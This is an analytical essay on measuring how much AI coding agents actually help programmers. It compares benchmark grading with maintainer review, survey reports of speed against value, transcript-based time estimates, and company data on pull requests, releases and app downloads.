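A correct solution can also fail SWE-bench Verified's tests. METR assumed that this never happens. To check, maintainers reviewed the 31 changes that had failed the tests, and METR found a valid solution for only one of the 27 issues involved. But METR had not selected these changes at random.

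In February 2026, OpenAI argued that the benchmark no longer measures progress at the frontier (Baker 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*). It had audited 138 problems that models often failed, and reported that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Those flawed problems number at least 82, or 16% of the benchmark, so Epoch AI's earlier estimate that between 5% and 10% of the problems were flawed now looks too low. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

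If the grader in METR's study rejected some good AI code, the models did better than METR assumed, and the average gap between grader and maintainers should be smaller. Such rejections don't affect the share of test-passing changes that maintainers refused, because those changes had all passed the grader. But a SWE-bench Verified score then combines two errors that partly cancel out, since the grader accepts some code that maintainers would refuse and rejects some good code. Nobody can tell the size of either error from the score alone.

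### FrontierCode, a benchmark for mergeable code

The software company Cognition introduced FrontierCode in June 2026 to measure whether a maintainer would merge a model's code. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how buyers compare agents. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each, according to Lu and colleagues.

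For every task, a maintainer writes a list of criteria and marks some as *blockers*, which a change must meet before anyone would merge it. A change that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the criteria it meets, with more weight on the important ones. Some criteria are ordinary tests. Others limit which files the change may touch, or require the model's own tests to fail on the original code, because a test that passes before the bug is fixed can't detect the bug. A language model grades qualities such as readability.

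Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in June, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and 51.8% on all 150. These scores are not the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. For example, a model would also score about 13% if it met every blocker on 20% of the tasks and earned two-thirds of the available marks on those.

The criteria can be strict. One task was to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The maintainer had made this a blocker, even though users would see the same text, because anyone who later changed the function would change only the first line of those warnings. That objection is reasonable, though another maintainer might have merged the code and tidied it up afterwards.

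Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) made the tasks larger and the standards stricter. Some new criteria test thoroughness, for example whether a model that fixes a bug in one place also fixes it in a similar place the instructions don't mention.

| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
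| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |

The models were the same in both columns, so the lower scores come from harder tasks and stricter criteria. Scores depend heavily on how strict maintainers are, and those of the two leading models fell far less when Cognition applied a stricter standard.

FrontierCode is better evidence about current models than METR's studies, but it has weaknesses. Maintainers wrote the criteria but did not read each AI-written change, so the benchmark is still an automated grader, though a much more demanding one. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* takes its results from Cognition and labels the benchmark "Not enough info". Lu and colleagues also use the same figure for two different claims, first that FrontierCode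 has 81% fewer false positives (wrong solutions that pass) than SWE-Bench Pro, and later that it has 81% fewer grading errors of all kinds than other leading benchmarks.

The FrontierCode announcement gives no human baseline like METR's 68%, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model's code is worse than what projects accept from people. Human code might not score very well. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition says its audits often found subtle faults in the merged versions. Some of the differences may have other causes, such as tasks that combine several changes.

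The difference between passing a test and satisfying an expert also appears outside ordinary programming. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published new tests of AI models for METR. One task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. AI agents did better in a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of their ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were not very original, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

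### What happens to AI-written changes in real projects

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests on GitHub and found that projects had merged 65% of those from Cursor, 59% from Claude Code and 54% from Devin. These rates are well above the 37.5% of test-passing changes that METR's maintainers accepted, but the two are hard to compare because people in real projects choose which jobs to give an agent and can improve its work before anyone merges it. Projects merged documentation and build-system changes more readily than complex code.

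Many of these merges may also have involved little checking. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites Duma and colleagues, who found that most AI-written pull requests get no human review. It also cites Watanabe and colleagues, who found that projects merged most pull requests from Claude Code, though people revised nearly half of those first.

Projects also refuse AI-written code for reasons other than its quality. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) looked at 8,106 AI-written fixes and identified 12 reasons projects closed some of them without merging. Failing tests and incomplete fixes were common problems, but timing and how a project organises its work also mattered.

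A better check is what happens to code after a project merges it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from AI agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high as for human pull requests in the same projects. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of AI changes would. Agents and humans may have worked on different kinds of task, so quality may not explain the whole difference. At the time of merging, almost nothing distinguished the changes that would need fixing from the rest.

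### What this implies about human review

The gap between graders and maintainers can become a perception gap when people treat the automated score as a measure of usefulness, for example when a manager reads that a model resolves 60% of issues and expects it to resolve 60% of the company's. Without such an expectation it is not a perception gap, because the score itself isn't anyone's belief about AI.

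In METR's studies, the automated grader overstated how much of the work was finished, and people corrected this by reading the code carefully and finding its faults. These reviewers had advantages that many users lack. The maintainers in the 2026 study knew their projects well, and METR paid them to review carefully. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had only a few minutes to check answers on unfamiliar material and approved many wrong ones.

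These results count against trusting a passing test or a quick look. A programmer who asks an agent for a fix, sees the tests pass and moves on has about as much information as the automated grader had. If the fix still needs 26 minutes of work, as METR roughly estimated for its four test-passing attempts, the programmer will overestimate how much time the agent has saved. If someone else does the remaining work weeks later, the programmer may never learn of the mistake. METR did not ask users in either of its code-review studies how much time they thought AI had saved, so it is unknown how often this happens.

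Even in careful review, the maintainers refused 32% of human fixes that their own projects had once merged, so a single refusal is weak evidence that a change is bad. METR treated the maintainers' decisions as correct, so its study can't show how often they accepted bad code. The one solution that the tests apparently rejected wrongly might be bad code that a maintainer accepted by mistake.

Some of the 32% may reflect projects raising their standards over time rather than error. METR had two maintainers for scikit-learn but divided the changes between them. If both had independently reviewed the same changes, their disagreements would have shown how much the decision depends on the reviewer.

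## What technical workers reported in 2026, and the difference between speed and value

A programmer can be right that AI saved her ten hours and still overrate how much it helped her, if the work it sped up didn't matter much. METR tried to separate speed from value when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It defined speed as the raw difference in how long tasks take, and value as what respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but on questions about the value of their work, the medians were between 1.4x and 2x.

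### Who answered, and what METR asked them

The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR found them through GitHub, university and conference directories, the social network X, and its own staff and their professional contacts. It paid about 70% of them an average of $200 each. They had been programming for 12 years on average but had used coding agents for only seven months, and half regularly used Claude Code.

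Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the selection effect could be large. METR suggests that the people who started and finished such a long survey may have already thought a lot about AI, or may hold unusual views on it. Their answers could differ from those of technical workers in general, and METR can't tell by how much.

The survey had one question about speed and three about value. For the value questions, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would need to hire to replace them. They also estimated what fraction of last month's value they would have produced without AI. Someone who would have needed two months should answer "half" to this last question, but METR found a meaningful discrepancy between the months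 and fraction answers. METR also expected higher numbers for the copies, because dividing one person's work among several is inefficient, but did not clearly find this. Part of the range from 1.4x to 2x therefore seems to come from the wording.

METR removed 10 of the original 359 respondents for giving too many inconsistent or impossible answers. The most common problem across the whole sample was shares of working time that added up to far more than 100%, but the 10 had a variety of problems. METR describes the remaining answers as broadly consistent, which is a little generous. Only about a third of respondents had no flagged answers, though some flags were for minor problems such as skipping a question. A stricter or looser filter would leave most of the findings unchanged, but could change the 3x figure for speed.

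### Estimates for 2025, 2026 and 2027

METR asked one of the value questions about three dates. The median respondent estimated an uplift of 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x in March 2027.

METR points out that the 1.3x for 2025 is close to what programmers in its first trial had forecast. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, which is a speed uplift of 1.32x. But this shows only that the two groups had similar beliefs. The programmers' measured uplift was 0.84x, so if the survey's respondents resembled them, the 1.3x is also too high.

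After the trial, the programmers thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, which was about 1.5 times the true figure. If people in 2026 overestimated by the same proportion, a reported 2x would be about 1.3x, and a reported 3x would be about 2x. This is a rough calculation, and there is no particular reason to expect the proportion to stay the same, since both the tools and the people were different.

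METR would like to survey the same people again in 2027 and compare their forecasts for that year with what they report then. This would show whether people can predict their own later opinions, but a person who always doubles the true figure could do that accurately and still be wrong about the benefit.

### METR's own staff gave the lowest answers

People who used AI more, had more experience with it or worked at startups reported larger gains in value. METR's employees reported the smallest gains of any group. METR offers four possible explanations:

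- They know about the perception gap in METR's earlier research and have corrected their estimates towards the truth.
- They know about it and have corrected too far.
- They do different work from the other respondents.
- They are less able to switch to the kinds of work where AI adds the most value.

METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. If that explanation is right, most of the other respondents are probably overestimating how much AI helps them. If either of the last two is right, AI actually helps METR's staff less, and their answers would be little evidence of how accurate anyone else is.

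The response rates suggest a fifth explanation. METR's staff and their contacts were far more likely to respond than people emailed by a stranger. If enthusiasts are more likely to answer a stranger's email, the other groups would contain a larger share of enthusiasts than METR's staff does, and would report larger gains even if everyone judged their own work perfectly.

METR could test part of this by describing the 2025 trial to a random half of the respondents before they answered. If that half gave lower estimates than the rest, it would show that knowing about the perception gap lowers people's answers, but not whether the lower answers were more accurate.

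### Seven people who claimed at least 10x

METR examined the seven respondents who answered 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. Two had public work it could see, and METR was confident that both were overstating their gains, or at least that an increase in value that large wasn't visible from outside. It was suspicious of two others because their claims about their agents didn't match its own sense of what agents can do. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity rather than value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two.

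So METR did not confirm a tenfold gain in value for any of the seven. But these were the most extreme answers, and METR warns that its review left a lot of room for its own biases. The seven are also only 2% of the sample, and because the median depends on the middle answers, it would not change much even if all seven were badly wrong. METR considers the typical answers plausible, but suspects people would have given lower ones if they had thought for longer.

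Respondents also said how much pay they would give up to keep their AI tools, and the median was 29% of a month's salary for one month of access. METR considers this weak evidence because it used Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate people's salaries from their employer and location, and some answers exceeded the person's estimated salary. What an employee would give up is also a poor measure of the value of their work, because most of that value goes to the employer. METR suggests giving future respondents a real chance of losing their AI tools for a month, so that their answers have consequences.

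Surveys have generally found larger gains from AI than field experiments have. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, when the tools were much better, so the difference shouldn't all be attributed to exaggeration.

### Why speed and value differ

People who get a tool that speeds up only some kinds of work will usually do more of those kinds. In its note on task substitution, METR therefore distinguishes three kinds of uplift. *Uplift on old tasks* is how much faster AI makes the work that filled a typical day before it was available. *Uplift on new tasks* is how much faster it makes the work that fills a typical day now. *Uplift in value* is how much more a day's work is worth with AI than without it. If $a$ stands for the uplift on old tasks, $v$ for the uplift in value and $b$ for the uplift on new tasks, METR expects that

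$$a \leq v \leq b.$$

The argument assumes that people choose the tasks that produce the most value in the time they have, and that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much.

1. With AI, a worker could keep to her old tasks and do $a$ times as much of each in a day. This would be worth $a$ times her old output. If she chooses a different mix, it must be worth at least as much, so the uplift in value is at least $a$.
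2. Without AI, her new tasks would take $b$ days. In one day she could have done $1/b$ of them, worth $1/b$ of what she now produces in a day. She chose her old tasks instead, so they must have been worth at least that much. Her new output is therefore worth at most $b$ times her old output.

Economists have used the same reasoning since the 1920s to measure the cost of living when people change what they buy in response to prices. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) give a formal proof in *Formal Uplift*.

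Suppose an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests. With AI, the engineer writes documents 1.5 times as fast and pull requests six times as fast.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per document | 60 | 40 |
| Minutes per pull request | 240 | 40 |
| Documents in a day | 4 | 6 |
| Pull requests in a day | 1 | 6 |

Before using AI, she completed four documents and one pull request in a 480-minute day. The same work would take 200 minutes with AI, an uplift of 2.4x. With AI, she now completes six documents and six pull requests in 480 minutes. That work would take 1,800 minutes without AI, an uplift of 3.75x.

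The uplift in value depends on how much the documents and pull requests are worth. METR's examples use the formula

$$\text{value} = \sqrt{\text{documents} \times \text{pull requests}},$$

which describes work where each is of little use without the other. It also makes an equal division of time the best choice both with and without AI. The engineer's value rises from $\sqrt{4 \times 1} = 2$ to $\sqrt{6 \times 6} = 6$, so the uplift in value is 3x, between the other two.

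The three figures are close together when AI speeds up every kind of work by similar amounts and further apart when it doesn't. In one of METR's examples, AI halves the time for pull requests but doesn't speed up documents, and the uplift is 1.33x on old tasks and 1.5x on new ones. If AI instead makes pull requests five times as fast, the uplift is 1.67x on old tasks, 2.24x in value and 3x on new tasks. The value and new-task figures happen to be fairly close to the survey's 2x for value and 3x for speed.

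### When the order breaks down

The assumption that people choose their tasks well is questionable here, because METR's 2025 trial found that programmers misjudged AI's effect on their work. METR acknowledges that people divide their time according to the uplift they believe they are getting, and that this could reverse the order.

For example, suppose documents and pull requests are equally valuable, each takes an hour without AI, and an engineer does four of each a day. She believes AI has halved the time a pull request takes, but it has actually increased that time to 75 minutes. She switches entirely to pull requests and finishes 6.4 a day. Her old tasks would have taken nine hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 0.89x. The uplift in value and the uplift on her new tasks are both lower, at 0.8x, because her mistake led her to do more of the work that AI slows down.

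The other assumption can fail too. If a team needs only one good report a week, a second is worth much less than the first, so value may rise by less than either measure of speed.

### Work that nobody would have done by hand

The difference between speed and value is greatest for what Cunningham and Whitfill call "Cadillac tasks", which people would never do without AI because they take too long, but do often once AI makes them quick. One of the two began using Claude Code to build apps for himself once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app from a single request. Each app took minutes instead of the months it would have taken before. He had written almost no personal software until then, which suggests that it was never worth much to him compared with the time it took. They argue against concluding that his productivity had risen enormously.

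The name seems to come from a comparison in an earlier draft, Cunningham's *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (2026). He suggests that AI is less like a price cut on every car than like a Cadillac that suddenly costs the same as a Toyota. Someone who used to buy a Toyota is better off, but not by the full difference between the two old prices. He also imagines using ChatGPT to do, in five minutes a day, literature reviews that would have taken eight hours by hand. He would seem to be doing 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day, even if he would never have spent a whole day on those reviews.

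Even a small amount of this work can have a large effect on reported speed. In its survey report, METR considers an academic who spends 10% of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If AI doesn't affect the rest of the week, the speed uplift is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 30 = 3.9.$$

METR was surprised that the survey's speed and value answers weren't further apart. People may not change their tasks as much as METR thought. Or they may find value hard to think about and partly answer in terms of speed when asked about value, which METR believes is common. If so, even the lower figures of 1.4x to 2x are too high.

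There is other evidence that AI leads people to take on extra work. In a survey of its own staff, Anthropic found that 27% of their work with Claude would not have been done otherwise. People also seem to notice some difference between doing more and producing more value. *EngThrive* cites a survey of developers who regularly use AI, in which 88% said it helped them complete more tasks and 71% said it increased their ability to deliver value to customers and the business. At least 17% therefore reported the first benefit but not the second.

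### A perception gap without a mistake

The engineer with 40-minute pull requests could truthfully say that AI has cut the time her current work takes by 73%. In a trial using the tasks she did before AI, the measured reduction would be 58%. Anyone who compared the two figures would report a perception gap of 15 percentage points, although she had made no mistake about either set of tasks.

If she then said her work was worth 3.75 times as much, she would be mistaken, because it was worth only three times as much. A person can report speed correctly and still overstate value. A vague question such as "How much more productive are you with AI?" makes this mistake easy to make, because it doesn't specify which tasks or which kind of benefit it covers. The wording of the question may therefore explain part of the gap between reported and measured benefit.

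This can't explain the gap in METR's first trial, because METR asked programmers about the same tasks it had timed. METR also saw no sign that AI had changed which tasks the programmers did. The explanation is more plausible for surveys from 2026, because agents have made many more large projects practical to try.

### An estimate from 5,305 transcripts

METR has also tried to estimate time savings without asking users to judge them or to work without AI. METR's Amy Deng collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4o summarized what Claude Code had done, and GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful part of the work by hand. Deng told GPT-5 to exclude failed attempts, abandoned plans and time spent setting up agents.

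She estimated the time people actually spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message, counting each period once even if they were using several agents. She then divided the first time by the second to get a *time savings factor*. The estimates for the seven people ranged from 2.1x to 11.6x, or from about 1.5x to 13x including statistical uncertainty.

The person with the highest factor averaged more than two main agents running at once and used Claude Code for over 11 hours on a typical active day. The person with the lowest factor averaged just over one agent and used Claude Code for about an hour and a quarter. Running several agents may save more time, but it may also lead people to take on less valuable jobs just to keep the agents running.

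Deng considers the factors a soft upper bound on how much AI raised productivity, and gives several reasons:

- People do some work only because AI makes it cheap. One staff member would not have done 3.5 of 8 sampled pull requests without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated unaided time.
- The transcripts leave out work that people do without AI. Someone who is four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings has an overall uplift of only 2.5x.
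- Staff specialize, so they would do their own tasks faster than a typical experienced engineer.
- GPT-5 usually gave longer times than people did, partly because it tended to assume that a task had succeeded if the user left without complaining.

The method may also undercount the time people spend with AI, since half an hour spent reading or testing the agent's code without typing adds nothing to the total. The most extreme sessions show how much the factor can depend on the estimate of unaided time. In one, a user asked the agent in two messages to evaluate 23 software tools. GPT-5 estimated that this would have taken 785 minutes by hand, which made the factor 196x. The user probably would not have spent 13 hours on the task without the agent.

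Deng also asked several staff how many times faster Claude Code had made their work on particular days. All their answers were lower than her estimates. They may have judged how long the work would have taken without AI better than GPT-5 did, so the difference isn't evidence that they underrated AI.

### Days with more than 24 hours of work

Epoch AI applied a similar method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three language models estimated how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and Epoch used the middle estimate. It then added up the estimated hours for each day on which any of 41 core contributors had worked. The total exceeded 24 hours on 2% of these days in the second quarter of 2025 and on 8% a year later.

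The starting figure comes from only about two days out of 101, but the share was even lower in the second half of 2025, so the rise in 2026 looks real. The meaning of the 24-hour line is less certain. The three models ranked the pull requests in nearly the same order, but on the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, which could turn a ten-hour day into a 25-hour one. Epoch also divided each pull request's hours equally among the days when someone saved code for it. A programmer who worked on something all week but saved it only on Friday would seem to have done a week's work in a day, with or without AI.

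Epoch treats the results as suggestive. It considers the estimates an upper bound on time saved because, without AI, engineers would have built less or built something different instead of writing the same code by hand.

### Why a model's guess does not replace a control group

Both studies follow a method from Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), and both use a language model to estimate how long tasks would have taken without AI, whereas a trial measures that time on comparable tasks. Any error in the model's estimate carries over into the result. If GPT-5's estimates are twice as long as they should be, a true speedup of 2x is reported as 4x. More transcripts would reduce random errors but not this systematic error.

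These predictions have had little checking. METR compared GPT-5's time estimates with 34 human estimates and found them within a factor of two or three on average. The human estimates were also guesses, because nobody had done the tasks by hand. Epoch AI notes that this check doesn't apply to its own study, which gave the models code changes instead of full transcripts.

Anthropic made a better comparison, using 1,000 software tasks with recorded times. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. That is respectable for a model that was given only a title and a short description. But Claude overestimated the times for short tasks and underestimated them for long ones. Estimates can also rank tasks well and still be wrong on average, as the forecasts in METR's first trial were.

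Even if the predictions were perfect, transcripts would contain only the tasks that people chose to do with AI. Anthropic estimated from 100,000 conversations that Claude cut the time for a task by about 80%. METR replies that this could be true of the paragraphs people ask Claude to translate, for example, but not of everything a translator does. The estimate would then measure the uplift on new tasks, which could be far above the uplift in value.

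Transcript studies like Deng's have one advantage over asking users, because they use records to estimate the time with AI, which the programmers in METR's first trial badly underestimated. Only the unaided time is a guess, and those programmers forecast it almost correctly. However, they were forecasting ordinary tasks of an hour or two in projects they knew well. A language model has to estimate the unaided time for jobs that nobody may ever have done by hand, such as evaluating 23 tools in one go.

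Deng suggests testing the method against a randomized trial. METR could start with the tasks that programmers did without AI in its own trials. It could give a model the finished code and compare the model's time estimates with the hours the programmers logged. This would show whether the model overestimates, on average, how long ordinary work takes, but not whether it does so for projects people attempt only because they have AI.

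## Code output, finished products and AI companies' figures about themselves

Companies often measure the benefit of AI by counting what their programmers produce. Lines of code and merged pull requests come from records, so nobody has to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. But writing code is an early stage of making software, and a large rise in code can lead to a much smaller rise in finished products. In that case, the amount of code overstates the benefit of AI, even if the count is correct.

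### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

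Other things at the company were also changing and may have caused some of this increase. Developers started using AI in different months, so He and colleagues could compare the change in each new user's output with the change among co-workers whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 36 after starting to use AI, while those co-workers go from 20 to 24. The new user's output has grown by a factor of 1.8 and the co-workers' by a factor of 1.2, so the researchers would credit AI with a factor of 1.8 ÷ 1.2 = 1.5.

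The main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more. If the estimate is right, a manager who credited AI with the whole 109% increase in output would be overestimating its effect.

The 46% is uncertain. Developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it, and those with a lot of code to write may have used it more for that reason. Two other methods, designed for cases where people adopt something at different times, gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these figures are too low, because the methods attribute the steep rise in early 2026 to the time period instead of to AI. They may be right, but the size of the effect then depends on how much of that rise is credited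 to AI.

Developers probably didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. But AI can write longer code for the same job, so larger pull requests don't prove that developers did more. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. As He and colleagues acknowledge, none of their checks measures the value of the added code.

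### Who checked the extra code

The number of pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while human review became rarer and lighter.

| | At the start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A human reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
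| A human approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People wrote comments on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold.

The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change stayed flat. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair. It is weak evidence against a gradual decline, because a high merge rate is a less reliable sign of quality when reviews have become less thorough, and developers rarely undo a change just because it is hard to maintain.

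The extra output also cost money. Spending on the coding agent Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or from less than $2 per pull request to about $19. A pull request may still be a bargain at that price, but the target was based only on the number of pull requests.

He and colleagues did not ask anyone at the company how much they thought AI had helped, so the study can't show whether managers there overrated the benefit. They consider their estimates an upper bound for other companies, since this one put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones it rose by 12%, which could be due to chance. That fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed programmers down on projects that were about ten years old.

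### From lines of code to apps that people use

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traced AI's effect through to published software, using public GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers and Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools. It compared each new user with a developer who never adopted the tool and had been about as active on the same date a year earlier. The comparison went back a year because many apparent non-users in 2025 may have been using AI privately.

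AI increased commits (the bundles of changes that programmers save as they work) by as much as 180%, but increased releases (the versions that a project publishes) by only 30%. The effect shrank at nearly every stage in between, both for autocomplete and for agents that work alongside the programmer.

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, predicted | Agents alongside the programmer, measured |
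|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | Starting point | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% |
| Repositories worked on | +14% | +13% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% |

The predictions come from a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human work, such as reviewing or testing. If the earlier stage produces $A$ times as much and the human work stays the same, output at the next stage rises by a factor of

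$$G = \left(\theta A^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + 1 - \theta\right)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}.$$

Here $\theta$ is how strongly a stage depends on what it receives from the stage before, and $\sigma$ is how easily that input can replace human work. Demirer and colleagues found that values of about 0.75 and 0.25 fit the autocomplete results best, which gives

$$G = \left(0.75A^{-3} + 0.25\right)^{-1/3}.$$

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, and substituting that for $A$ gives 1.54, the predicted 54% rise in files. Applying the formula again to each result produces the rest of the column. Even if AI could write unlimited code, the number of files would rise by only 59%, and releases by about 9%, hardly more than with autocomplete. Agents did better than this because they also help with later stages. The model is very simplified, and it assumes that people don't move time from writing code to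 reviewing it. If they did, more of the gain in code would carry over to the later stages.

The 180% rise in commits is the sum of 36% for autocomplete, 109% for agents that work alongside the programmer and 34% for agents that work on their own. The autocomplete figure comes from people who adopted it in 2022 and the others from people who adopted agents in 2025, so the study did not follow anyone through the whole increase. The 30% rise in releases leaves out agents that work on their own, because they can't publish a release. Without those agents, the rise in commits is about 145%, still almost five times the rise in releases.

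Demirer and colleagues also averaged each person's percentage change, which gives occasional programmers as much weight as busy ones. Agents that work alongside the programmer raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active, so total output probably rose by much less than 180%.

### More apps, but no more downloads

About 100,000 new iPhone apps were released in April 2026, compared with between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the coding agents of 2025. The number of new Chrome extensions also rose sharply. But new apps as a group did not get more ratings or downloads in their first three months than earlier ones had. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

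Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps are not giving people a better choice either, because apps that did would have found at least a small audience. The figures don't quite support this. The share of new iPhone apps with ten or more ratings fell from 21% to 14%, but if the number of new apps doubled, the number with that many ratings still rose by a third.

The missing downloads could mean that the new apps are poor, that people have limited time to look for apps, or that the apps need more than three months to catch on. In Eastwood's MIT Sloan article, *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer attributes the smaller rise in releases to human work that AI has not sped up, including technical tasks that AI doesn't do well. He suggests moving staff to the later stages of development.

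### What these studies can attribute to AI

The evidence that AI increased commits is fairly strong. To check whether people simply start using new tools when they are about to be busy, Demirer and colleagues looked at two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, but commits rose 23% after people adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different computers. Even if that whole rise reflects busy people adopting new tools, it is much smaller than the 109% rise for agents. But the comparison group comes from a year earlier, so the estimated effect of AI could include anything else that changed between the two years.

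The evidence on releases is more limited because the researchers could include only developers who had already published releases in the weeks before adopting AI. The app-store figures have no comparison group, so they show that more apps appeared after coding agents became available, but not how many of them AI made possible.

The two studies also suggest different reasons why the benefit grew over time. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the benefit grew as developers used AI more, but better models came out in the same months and the researchers could not separate the two effects. Demirer and colleagues found that, for people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect on output fell, levelled off, and rose sharply only when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. This suggests that better models mattered more than practice, although early adopters may not be typical.

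### Danish workers' reports and their payroll records

Time that workers save with AI may have no visible effect on their pay or hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) linked surveys of Danish workers about AI chatbots to administrative records of their earnings and hours. The workers reported that chatbots made them more productive, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT launched. Their estimates rule out any effect larger than 2%.

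The reported savings averaged only about an hour in a 37-hour week. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, round the average to 3% of working time. An early abstract, quoted in a forum discussion with the same title, gives it as 2.8%.

The payroll records don't show that the workers were wrong. According to Futurism, more than 80% of them said they had used the time they saved to do more work, and fewer than 10% said they had taken it as time off. If a tenth of the saved time became time off, recorded hours would fall by 0.3%, too little for the study to detect. The extra work might not raise pay either, since employers can keep the benefit.

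The University of Chicago's summary of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* reports no effect on hours or earnings, even among workers who reported large gains. These workers may have overestimated their gains, or they may have produced more for the same pay. Hours and earnings can't show which, because neither measures how much someone gets done. The results cover chatbots only up to late 2024, before coding agents were in wide use.

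### Anthropic's figures about itself

Anthropic has published several figures on how much AI speeds up its own work. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, collects them in a mid-2026 note.

| What Anthropic reported | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per contributor per day, compared with 2021–2024 | April to June 2026 | 8x |
| Staff's median estimate of the gain in their own output | March 2026 | 4x |
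| Overall pace of Anthropic's AI progress | April 2026 | "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI |

These figures measure different things, so they could all be correct. Writing eight times as much code does not mean doing eight times as much research, for the same reasons that releases did not increase as much as commits. The finding on overall progress comes from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which also states that the speedup was mostly in engineering and less in research judgment.

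The staff estimate is the most likely to contain a perception gap. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about the tasks they do now, with AI available. As the previous section explained, this can give a much higher number than the gain in value.

### Kwa's calculation

Kwa tried to work out from the code figure how much more research each person at Anthropic was getting done. In his simplest model, a researcher's output $Y$ depends on the amount of code $q_n$ and the amount of everything else $q_o$, such as planning experiments and writing:

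$$Y = q_n^{\beta}\, q_o^{1-\beta}.$$

The number $\beta$ is the share of time that researchers spent on code before AI. If code rises by a factor of $M$ and everything else stays the same, research output rises by a factor of $M^{\beta}$. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time on code, so

$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.8.$$

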